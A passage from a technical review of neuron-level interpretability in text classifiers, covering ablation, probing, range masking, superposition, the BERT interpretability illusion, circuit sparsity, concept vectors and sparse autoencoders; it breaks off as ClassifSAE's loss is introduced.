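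Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean sometimes does more damage than setting it to zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that zero did significantly less damage in convolutional image networks, perhaps because ReLU units are often at zero anyway. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats deletion as one point on a scale and measures how an effect varies with the strength of the intervention. Lowering a neuron's activation in steps would similarly show whether the classification changes gradually or only at an extreme value.

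Other components may also compensate for the ablated one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated an attention layer in a language model, another attention layer increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual attention heads, though the compensation was imperfect and noisy. A small effect after ablation can therefore understate what the component does in the intact network. Neurons in an ordinary last dense layer cannot compensate for each other in this way, because none of them receives another's output, but they can still duplicate each other.

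Finally, ablation removes everything a neuron does at once, so if removing a neuron labelled "software" changes a decision, the effect may come from something the label doesn't mention. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits a neuron's outgoing weights into channels, each associated with its own set of words. Removing one channel cut its words' share of those decoded from the weights by 87–90%, while removing a different channel from the same neuron raised that share by 14–24%.

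### Selective units and the sentiment neuron

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) already tested text networks by removal. It examined both the decisions that got worse after a removal and those that improved, since an improvement shows that the network was relying on the wrong thing.

Morcos and colleagues asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured a unit's selectivity as

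$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its mean on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on Sci/Tech and 1 elsewhere would score 0.5. They then removed units from three image networks and measured the increase in test loss. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. Later layers showed no relationship. Many highly selective units could go with almost no effect.

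This result is weaker evidence against selective units than it seems, because the accuracy loss is averaged over all classes. If removing a unit lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points on only one of four equally large classes, overall accuracy falls by 2 points. With 1,000 classes, it falls by 0.008 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) examined each class separately and found that some units mattered more for particular classes than random directions in the same layer did. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), removing many units together also suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial, and a study of language networks found that units selective for linguistic features mattered more than less selective ones.

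Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron of Radford and colleagues and retrained the linear classifier on the remaining neurons. They did this on four sets of reviews, with these accuracies:

| Neurons available | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

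They also removed neurons one by one, starting with the highest-weighted. When only about 100 were left, the classifier still did as well as it did with the sentiment neuron alone.

The table shows that a classifier can perform well without the sentiment neuron, but the original classifier probably did use it, since it gave the neuron an unusually large weight. The classifier was retrained after the neuron was removed, so training could have shifted weight to other neurons with similar information. Removing the neuron while leaving all the other weights unchanged would test whether it influenced the original classifier's decisions.

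### Encoded and used information

Belinkov warns that a network may not use the information that probes find in it. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) applied this warning to single neurons. It studied grammatical properties such as tense and gender in multilingual BERT, a model that predicts words, and compared three ways of ranking the 768 neurons in a layer. Two of the rankings came from probes. The third, Probeless, ranks neurons by how much their mean activation differs between the values of a property, such as past and present.

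The usual way to evaluate a ranking of neurons is to train a probe on the top-ranked ones and measure its accuracy. But in some cases, one type of probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than another did with its own best ranking. High accuracy may therefore be due more to the probe than to the neurons.

Antverg and Belinkov then changed the top neurons and looked at the model's predictions. Zero ablation was uninformative because in most cases they could set 200 to 400 neurons to zero without any effect, and after 600 to 700 the model mostly predicted meaningless punctuation. Shifting the activations towards another value of the property worked much better. For Spanish gender in layer 2, zeroing 50 neurons changed 1% of the predictions, none of them in the intended way. Shifting the same 50 produced errors in 49%, and in 37% the model predicted the right word with the wrong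 gender.

Probeless usually did worse than the other rankings in the probing tests, but it was generally the best at finding neurons that changed the output. For Spanish number in layer 12, shifting 80 neurons from the Probeless ranking produced the intended error in 40% of cases. The probe-based rankings produced it in 23% and 16% of cases, and needed 150 and 140 neurons to do so.

These shifts are large, however. The top-ranked neuron moved by eight times the difference between the two means, so a neuron that averages 1 for masculine words and 2 for feminine words would go up by 8. Such values may never occur naturally. The experiment shows that the neurons *can* control gender, but it is less certain evidence of how much they normally do.

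A more recent method, *NEAT* (2025), selects neurons by their effect on the output from the start. It removes each neuron in turn and picks those whose removal most changes the probability of words that represent a concept. However, a neuron that raises the probability of words about software may not respond to texts about software.

### Masking whole neurons or ranges of activation

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, ran the most extensive of these tests on text classifiers. They used fine-tuned versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, along with Llama-3.2-3B, which was given a few examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned. The datasets were AG News, Emotions (six categories), DBpedia (14 categories), and two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST2. The datasets' categories served as the concepts.

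For each category, one experiment ranked the neurons of the penultimate layer by mean absolute activation on training texts from that category. It compared two interventions on the top 50% of neurons for BERT and GPT-2 and the top 30% for Llama. Neuron masking sets all these neurons to zero on every text. Range masking sets one of them to zero only if its activation lies within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean for the target category. For example, if the target category is Sci/Tech and a neuron averages 4 on it with a standard deviation of 0.4, the range is 3 to 5. An activation of 4.2 is set to zero, while an activation of 2 on a Business article is left unchanged.

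The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the target category and on the others:

| Model and dataset | Target, whole neurons | Others, whole neurons | Target, ranges | Others, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | −27.1 | +1.2 | −26.1 | +1.3 |
| BERT, Emotions | −29.1 | +1.3 | −27.9 | +1.4 |
| BERT, DBpedia | −2.8 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2, AG News | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
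| GPT-2, Emotions | −73.5 | −10.3 | −73.7 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBpedia | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama, AG News | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | −79.5 | −69.6 | −79.7 | −59.4 |
| Llama, DBpedia | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

Range masking does about as much damage to the target class as the other method, and usually less to the other classes. The two methods gave similar results on the film reviews. On SST2, for example, BERT lost only 4 to 8 points on the target class with either method.

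The change in accuracy reflects only part of the effect. On DBpedia, whole-neuron masking lowered BERT's accuracy by only 2.8 points, but the mean probability of the correct category fell from 99% to about 21%. The correct category usually still had the highest probability because the rest was spread over the 13 other categories.

The results also varied between categories in ways the averages don't show. For GPT-2 on AG News, range masking cut the loss on the other categories from 23.1 to 1.9 points when the target was World, but raised it from 2.4 to 8.0 points when the target was Sci/Tech. On average, the other categories' probabilities fell further with range masking (22 points) than with whole-neuron masking (16 points). One likely reason is that the ranges overlap. By the researchers' measure, the ranges for about half of the pairs of categories in this model overlapped by more than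 50%.

For Llama, masking looks more like general damage than the removal of a concept, since the other AG News categories lost 66 points. Llama's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.0 to 12.8 with whole-neuron masking and to 8.0 with range masking. When Haider and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with their means on Wikipedia text instead of zero, the loss in the other categories fell to about 38 points, but perplexity rose to between 28 and 30.

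The effect of masking also depends on the layer. On Emotions, masking 20% of GPT-2's neurons in the last layer lowered accuracy by an average of 57 points on the target emotion and 6 points on the others. In layer 3, masking the neurons chosen for one emotion raised accuracy on that emotion by 2 points and lowered it on the others by 87.

These experiments support claims about large groups of neurons and whole categories, but not about single neurons or narrower concepts such as "software". The ranking also favours neurons that are strongly active for every category. Haider and colleagues tested narrower concepts in Llama, including pronouns and brackets, but for predicting the next token rather than classifying texts.

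### From the neuron's effect to the concept's effect

An ablation needs a control, because removing anything large enough will do some harm. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) removes a sentiment direction from the activations of three language models and compares the effect with that of removing random directions of the same size. Only removing the sentiment direction made sentiment harder to read off, by 37.2 percentage points in Qwen3-8B. For a labelled neuron, a suitable control would be to remove other neurons with similar activations and outgoing weights of similar size. Choosing these neurons from the same category would make the test stricter.

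Even a well-controlled ablation tests the neuron and not its label. If a neuron labelled "Iraq" responds to all World news, removing it will lower the World score, and it would be easy to take this as proof that the classifier relies on Iraq. To test the concept, one has to change the text as well:

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The label fits on new texts, including texts from the same category without the concept | The neuron responds to the concept |
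| Removing the neuron changes the decision more than removing comparable neurons | The neuron affects the decision |
| Replacing only the concept in a text changes the decision | The concept affects the decision |
| Copying the neuron's original activation into the edited text's run restores the decision | The concept affects the decision through this neuron |

The copy-paste examples of Mu and Andreas are evidence of the third kind, since they changed the text but not the neurons.

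Suppose the classifier puts the headline "Iraq's footballers win a qualifying match" under World, but switches to Sports when the researcher replaces "Iraq" with "Japan". The researcher then runs the Japan headline with the seven Iraq and Gaza neurons held at their values from the Iraq headline. If the category goes back to World, and doing the same with seven comparable neurons doesn't change it, then the word "Iraq" caused the error through the Iraq and Gaza neurons. If the category stays at Sports, the word affected the decision in some other way, and the labels explain little about it.

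The test needs to count how often the category changes across many pairs of headlines, because a single pair may be unrepresentative. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* distinguishes between the global and the conditional importance of a concept, which can differ greatly. If a concept occurs in 2% of articles and determines the category of half of those, it determines only 1% of all classifications. It would be misleading to say that this concept "drives" the classifier's decisions in general, but fair to say so for articles that contain it.

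## Why one neuron often does not stand for one concept

Testing a label on a neuron assumes that the neuron stands for one concept, but a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives the best-known explanation of why such neurons exist.

Some researchers describe a network's activations in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have words for them. Each feature has a direction in activation space, and when several features are present, their directions add up. Each neuron is one axis of this space. If a feature's direction lies along a neuron's axis and no other feature affects that axis, the neuron stands for that feature alone. But a layer can represent more features than it has neurons, and then the directions have to overlap, which is called superposition.

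### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent software, Iraq and football, and that its activations can be negative. It can place the three features 120 degrees apart:

$$w_{\text{software}} = (1,\,0), \qquad w_{\text{Iraq}} = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_{\text{football}} = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the feature's direction, adds the products, and applies ReLU:

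| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Software, Iraq and football before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| software | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Iraq | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| football | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| software and Iraq | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Neither neuron stands for one feature. Neuron 1's activation goes up for software and down for Iraq and football, while neuron 2's goes up for Iraq and down for football. A researcher who looked only at neuron 2's highest activations would label it "Iraq" and miss its response to football.

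The next layer nevertheless recovers any single feature perfectly, because ReLU removes the negative interference. Errors arise only when features occur together. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of texts, two or more coincide in about 0.03% of them. Giving software and Iraq a neuron each and dropping football would instead lose information in 1% of texts. But if each feature occurs in half of all texts, two or more coincide in half of them, and superposition causes far more errors. The triangle has a lower average squared error than dropping football as long as each feature occurs in fewer than about 46% of texts.

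Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it arranged all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so each feature makes its neighbours look 31% present. Because this interference is positive, ReLU removes it only if the network first subtracts a constant, which also weakens the real signal.

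Larger layers have room for many more directions. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues show that superposition can arise in training, though they caution that it is very unclear how far their toy models represent real networks.

### Rotating the axes

A neuron can also mix concepts when the layer has enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents software and football as perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Each neuron then responds to both concepts. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, whereas Feldhus and Kopf treat polysemantic neurons as a consequence of superposition.

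Whether training has any reason to line features up with the axes depends on what the network does with the activations. Take the toy network from the beginning and remove its ReLU. One can now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees, multiplying the incoming weights and biases by a rotation matrix $R$ and the outgoing weights by its inverse:

$$Vh = (VR^{-1})(Rh)$$

Every text gets the same scores as before, but each new neuron is a mixture of the old ones. The two versions are the same function, so a researcher could not work out from the classifier's behaviour which pair of axes to label.

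With the ReLU in place, the rotation no longer cancels out. For "Striker scores twice in cup final", the weighted sums are $-0.5$ and $1.5$, which ReLU turns into $0$ and $1.5$. If we rotate the sums first, they become $-1.41$ and $0.71$, and ReLU gives $0$ and $0.71$. Rotating these back gives $0.5$ and $0.5$. Both class scores are then $0.5$, so the probability of Sports falls from 99% in the original network to 50%. ReLU acts on each axis separately, so the choice of axes affects the result. In general, the only linear changes that can be undone after a ReLU without affecting the result are reordering the neurons and multiplying them by positive numbers.

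Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis, and usually reserve the word "neuron" for them. Convolutional filters and a transformer's feed-forward neurons qualify. The units of an LSTM also qualify, because its gates multiply the state one number at a time. Word embeddings and the running sum of vectors that a transformer passes from layer to layer don't qualify. BERT base outputs 768 numbers per token at each layer. These numbers are a normalised version of that sum, and they count as neurons in the broad sense used by Sajjad and colleagues.

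A privileged basis allows features to line up with neurons, but superposition can still prevent this. Bau and colleagues tested for this alignment in an image network with their rotation experiment and found a good deal of it.

### One neuron on four collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, set out to find meaningful neurons among those 768 numbers. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT base, without fine-tuning it, and recorded the marker token's values in the final layer. In three of the collections, neuron 221 seemed to have these meanings:

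| Collection | What the most activating sentences have in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | A character takes out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie |

Anyone who had used only the Quora questions would have labelled the neuron "meanings of songs" with some confidence.

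Annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were a neuron's top-activating sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 20 of 25 neurons (80%), compared with 4 of 29 random sets (14%). Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. But the top sentences for 27 of 33 random directions in activation space (82%) also showed patterns, so the neurons were no easier to interpret than random directions. We would expect this from a layer without a privileged basis, and it doesn't show that ReLU neurons are equally arbitrary.

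Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and to share a theme. The four collections also occupy different regions, so a different group of neighbours ranks highest in each. Annotators also contributed, because some found patterns far more readily than others.

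Ten sentences are also an extreme sample of the 164,246 Quora questions, only 0.006% of the collection. The 1% of questions furthest from the others accounted for 48% of all top activations, but leaving out these outliers did not remove the illusion.

A better test uses the whole range of activations. The researchers sorted each collection by a neuron's activation, cut it into five equal parts, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one part to the next. By chance, this would happen for one word in 60 (1.7%). It happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some directions in BERT track the same words in all four collections, but most of the relationships that look solid in one collection do not hold in all of them.

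For the AG News network, "on news items, this neuron responds to software" is a useful label if the classifier will only ever read news. If it has to sort forum posts or contracts, a researcher needs to repeat the labelling on those texts. The sentences that GPT-4 wrote for each label would not expose a second meaning unless the ten non-target sentences happened to cover it. If neuron 55 also responded to recipes, for example, its software sentences would still activate it.

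Merging several collections into one list before taking the top texts can also hide a neuron's patterns, so the researcher has to look at each collection separately. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the collections in pairs, the ranges of a neuron's ten highest activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, one collection's top ten all activated the neuron more than any sentence in the other, so a merged top ten would contain nothing from the second collection.

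### Many neurons for one concept

The same five-part test also revealed the opposite problem, that a single word or symbol can be related to many neurons. The frequency of the quotation mark changed steadily along 125 of the 768 neurons, that of "can" along 120, and that of "god" along 76. Labelling all 125 neurons "quotation mark" would probably not be informative.

When several neurons share a concept, they may duplicate each other, or each may represent only part of it. If seven neurons all respond to any mention of Iraq, the label "Iraq" is right for each, and any one of them can detect the concept. If instead one responds to Baghdad, another to Mosul and a third to Iraqi politicians, the label is too broad for each of them, although together they represent Iraq well. A method that tests neurons one at a time may then find no representation of Iraq in the layer.

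Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, use probes limited to $k$ neurons to study how concentrated a concept is. If a probe for "Iraq" reaches 90% accuracy with one neuron and 91% with ten, the single neuron carries nearly all the information about the concept that the ten do. If it reaches 65% with one and 91% with ten, the concept is spread across several neurons. To check for duplicates, a researcher can remove the best neuron and train the one-neuron probe again. If accuracy stays near 90%, a second neuron holds the same information, just as several other neurons held the same information as the sentiment neuron.

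### Whether a small classifier has the same problems

A general language model has to predict every kind of text. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 feed-forward neurons in each layer to handle recipes, contracts, poems and program code, most of which are absent from any given text. Superposition is useful under these conditions. The last layer of the AG News classifier has 64 neurons and has to separate only four categories. Its decision depends on three weighted sums of the 64 activations, such as the differences between the scores for World, Sports and Business and the score for Sci/Tech, so there seems to be little need for unrelated features to share neurons.

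That layer is also poorly suited to superposition, because there is no ReLU between it and the class scores. ReLU neurons cannot represent the triangle above, which needs negative activations, but they could represent each concept by a pair of active neurons. With 64 neurons there are 2,016 pairs, and each neuron would belong to 63 of them. Another ReLU neuron could detect a pair by computing $\max(0,\,a+b-1)$, which is 1 if both neurons output 1 and 0 if only one does.

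A weighted sum of the last layer's neurons cannot always separate two categories whose concepts share neurons. Suppose Iraq activates neurons 1 and 2, Indonesia 3 and 4, football 1 and 3, and tennis 2 and 4. Let $w_i$ be how much neuron $i$ favours World over Sports. To classify all four correctly, $w_1+w_2$ and $w_3+w_4$ must both lie above some threshold, while $w_1+w_3$ and $w_2+w_4$ must both lie below it. This is impossible because both pairs of sums add up to $w_1+w_2+w_3+w_4$. The last layer therefore cannot mix concepts from different categories as freely as an earlier layer can.

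A neuron in a small classifier can easily mix concepts from the same category, because the classification task does not penalise it for responding to both Iraq and Indonesia, which are both evidence for World. A small classifier should therefore have fewer arbitrary mixtures than a language model, and more broad neurons that duplicate each other. The repeated "Iraq and Gaza" labels fit this expectation. The same reasoning does not apply to the classifier's encoder, because later steps there can filter interference.

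This argument rests on the network's design, and the theory behind it is still incomplete. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) note in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that most work on superposition has assumed sparse, uncorrelated features. In news, "Baghdad" and "Iraq" often occur together, so letting them overlap does a different amount of harm than in the triangle. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the amount of superposition also depends on weight decay, a setting that controls how strongly training shrinks the weights. Two AG News networks with identical layers but different training settings might therefore differ in how readable their neurons are.

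Bolukbasi and colleagues studied random directions, and a similar experiment would be easy to run on the AG News classifier. A researcher could draw 64 random directions in the layer, compute each text's value along them, and label and test them the same way as the neurons. If as many of their labels passed, there would be no reason to treat the neurons as more meaningful units than random directions, however well individual neurons scored.

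### Recent defences of the neuron

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of components that account for a model's behaviour on one task. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, where Llama-3.1-8B has to continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". They measured the difference $m$ between the scores of the two verbs, and set every neuron outside the circuit to its mean activation:

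$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{all at their means})}{m(\text{intact model}) - m(\text{all at their means})}$$

If the difference is 5 for the intact model, 1 with everything set to its mean, and 4.6 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is $(4.6 - 1)/(5 - 1) = 0.9$. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit to its means, which should leave little of the behaviour.

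About 200 feed-forward neurons, counted separately at each token, came close to a perfect result on both measures. The same method needed about as many components with sparse autoencoders, the usual replacement for neurons. Neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the output vector of the feed-forward step. The coordinates of that vector are not a privileged basis, and circuits built from them were about 100 times larger than circuits of actual neurons. Better estimates of each neuron's effect removed the remaining difference between neurons and sparse autoencoders.

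In a second experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state. By contrast, Huang and colleagues had found no task in GPT-2 XL where changing one neuron changed the answer.

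However, a small circuit shows only that few neurons matter for a task, not what those neurons do in other texts. A neuron in the "Texas" group could also respond to something unrelated to geography. The researchers also chose the 23 neurons by hand, partly because their descriptions made sense, and several groups contained two to six neurons. The results therefore support labelling small groups of neurons for a given task better than labelling each neuron with one concept.

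Another approach is to train networks so that their neurons are easier to interpret. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* discusses an early attempt that changed the activation function. One hypothesis is that features aligned with neurons dominated the activations when present, while other features stayed weak until a later normalisation step amplified them.

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies transformers trained with most weights forced to zero. Rotating the neuron axes of such a network would turn many of the zeros into other numbers, so sparse weights give those axes a special status. On simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predict text equally well. Removing the circuits severely damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient. *Individual Parameters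 in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many single weights in such models have an explanation, unlike those in ordinary dense models. These findings don't help explain an existing dense classifier, though the OpenAI work also trains linear maps, called bridges, that translate between a dense model and a sparse one.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata makes the boldest case for interpreting individual neurons. He rejects superposition as the explanation for the classic polysemantic neurons, although he had helped to propose it. The most famous of these neurons, in the image network InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, but he says it detects a V shape. He attributes most other apparent mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to related inputs during training. For example, a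 language neuron that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also reports that after ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

One researcher's figures for language models are preliminary. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an estimate that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job and 7% have two related jobs. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning, compared with 1.7% that the researcher could interpret in 2023. Thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Even the two GPT-2 XL figures may rest on different standards, because a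 researcher can judge that a neuron has one main meaning although its description predicts its activations badly.

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. He also says that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to MIT Technology Review as cited in *Media Monitor* (2026).

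Nanda's objection is serious, because a vague enough concept can fit any set of inputs. The V-shape label is specific enough to test and could turn out to be wrong. The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face.

Whether a neuron in a text classifier looks polysemantic depends partly on the vocabulary of labels. Cammarata advises trying to describe a neuron without listing groups of nouns, but Das and colleagues kept only nouns. If a neuron in an AG News classifier responded to football transfers and company takeovers, its label would be something like "striker, merger". That looks like an arbitrary mixture, but the neuron might be responding to one organisation buying something from another. In that case, an article about a museum buying a painting should activate it, while a match report and a company's quarterly results should not. If the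 match report and the results activate the neuron but the museum article does not, the neuron does respond to a mixture of concepts.

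## Labelling directions and sparse features instead of neurons

If one neuron responds to Baghdad and another to Mosul, the label "Iraq" is too broad for either but may fit the sum of their activations. A weighted sum of neuron activations defines a direction in activation space. Once researchers have done the extra work of finding a direction, they can treat a text's value along it like a neuron's activation and test a label for it in the same way.

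### Concept activation vectors

When the researcher already has a concept in mind, the simplest way is to train a linear probe on a layer's activations $h$ for texts with and without it. The probe's weights $w$ give the direction, called a concept activation vector:

$$P(\text{concept} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}, \qquad v = \frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

The value of a text along this direction is $v \cdot h$. Here is an example with invented activations for two neurons:

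| Text | About Iraq? | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baghdad market reopens | yes | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Mosul rebuilds its university | yes | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Rail link joins Baghdad and Mosul | yes | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Jordan elects a parliament | no | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Striker scores twice in cup final | no | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chipmaker ships software update | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No cut-off on neuron 1 separates the groups, because its activation is 0 on the Mosul text and 1 on the Jordan text. Neuron 2 fails in the same way on the Baghdad text. Each neuron has an AUC of 0.72. The sum of the two activations is at least 3 for every Iraq text and at most 2 for the others, so it separates the groups perfectly. The two neurons are symmetrical in this example, so the probe weights them equally, and $v = (0.71,\,0.71)$.

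*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* names TCAV (2018) as one of the first methods to find such directions and measure their influence on a classifier's decisions. TCAV calculates how the score $z_k$ of class $k$ changes when the activations $h$ move slightly along $v$, $\nabla_h z_k \cdot v$, and reports the share of the class's texts for which this change is positive. In the last hidden layer, the gradient is the class's row of outgoing weights, which is the same for every text, so the share is always 0 or 1. The share is therefore informative only in earlier layers.

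To remove the concept from a text, one can subtract its component along $v$:

$$h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v$$

For the Baghdad text, this turns $(3, 0)$ into $(1.5, -1.5)$. A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative value, so later layers may react to the $-1.5$ as well as to the missing concept.

Concept activation vectors also share the weaknesses of probes. If the texts that don't mention Iraq include no other World news, the direction may represent the whole World category rather than just Iraq.

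### Searching for concepts that change the prediction

Unsupervised methods look for directions without being given a concept. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models’ Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, objected that earlier ones often found directions that accompany a prediction but have no effect on it. Their method, HI-Concept, learns a small set of concept vectors $c_1, \dots, c_n$. A concept's activation $p_i$ is $h\cdot c_i$, or zero if that falls below a threshold. A small network $g$ then reconstructs the layer's activations from these few numbers, and the rest of the classifier, $\psi$, turns the activations into class probabilities. Training minimises

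$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\bigl(\psi(h),\,\psi(g(p))\bigr) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} + \lambda_e\,\tfrac{1}{d}\lVert h-g(p)\rVert^2 - \lambda_c \sum_i \bigl|\psi(g(p)) - \psi(g(p_{\setminus i}))\bigr|$$

The first term, a cross-entropy, is low when the reconstruction gives the same probabilities as the original activations. The second term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$, keeps each concept close to some real examples and different from the other concepts. The third term measures the error in reconstructing the $d$ activations. The last term, summed over training texts, rewards concepts whose removal changes the probabilities ($p_{\setminus i}$ is $p$ with concept $i$ set to zero). The first two terms come from an older method, ConceptSHAP.

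Zhao and colleagues extracted ten concepts from classifiers for IMDB and AG News. For BERT on AG News, the reconstruction gave the same category as the original activations for 99.9% of texts, and removing one concept changed this figure by 10.5 percentage points on average. ConceptSHAP's concepts changed it by 4.4 points, and HI-Concept's changed it by only 3.0 without the last term. Zhao and colleagues report a larger impact than every baseline on all models, but in their table, a variational autoencoder's concepts changed the probabilities slightly more (0.049 compared with 0.045) for a transformer trained from scratch on AG News.

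One concept, with the keywords "NBA", "football", "Yankees" and "coach", is close to the Sports category. Another has the keywords "fed", "stocks", "oil", "dollar" and "crude". Zhao and colleagues interpret it as World news about global finance, though the words look more like Business. They found that the predictions changed most when the number of concepts was close to the number of categories. A method that favours concepts with large effects on the decision may therefore tend to rediscover the categories.

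In a human study, four annotators read 100 AG News items and chose up to three words in each that they thought had caused the predicted label. HI-Concept gave these words an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for ConceptSHAP. But the annotators chose words that *should* matter to a sensible reader, so a correct explanation would score badly if the classifier relied on an accidental pattern, as the "Posting" classifier did.

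The method's measure of impact also has a problem, because the last term of the loss trains the network $g$ as well as the concepts. Training can therefore make the output of $g$ change sharply when a concept is missing, even if the original classifier depended on that concept much less.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is also a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations, but it usually has more features than the layer has neurons, and only a few of them are active for any input:

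$$s = \sigma(Eh + e), \qquad \hat h = Ds + b$$

Each column of $D$ is a feature's direction, and $s_j$ is the activation of feature $j$. The original version uses ReLU for $\sigma$ and minimises $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j |s_j|$, so every active feature adds to the loss. The TopK version keeps the $K$ highest values and sets the others to zero. With $K = 2$, for instance, $(0.2,\ 1.4,\ 0.9,\ 0.1)$ becomes $(0,\ 1.4,\ 0.9,\ 0)$.

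Researchers hope this undoes superposition. In the earlier example where software, Iraq and football share two neurons, an ideal sparse autoencoder would have three features and would convert the Iraq text's activations from $(-0.5,\ 0.87)$ to $(0, 1, 0)$. A researcher could then use any neuron-labelling method to label the second feature "Iraq".

### ClassifSAE

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on every token of a large, varied collection of text. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues adapted the TopK version to classifiers and called the result ClassifSAE. They train it on the classifier's own training texts and use one vector per text, from the marker token in BERT-style models and from the last token before the answer in GPT-style ones. The loss has three parts:

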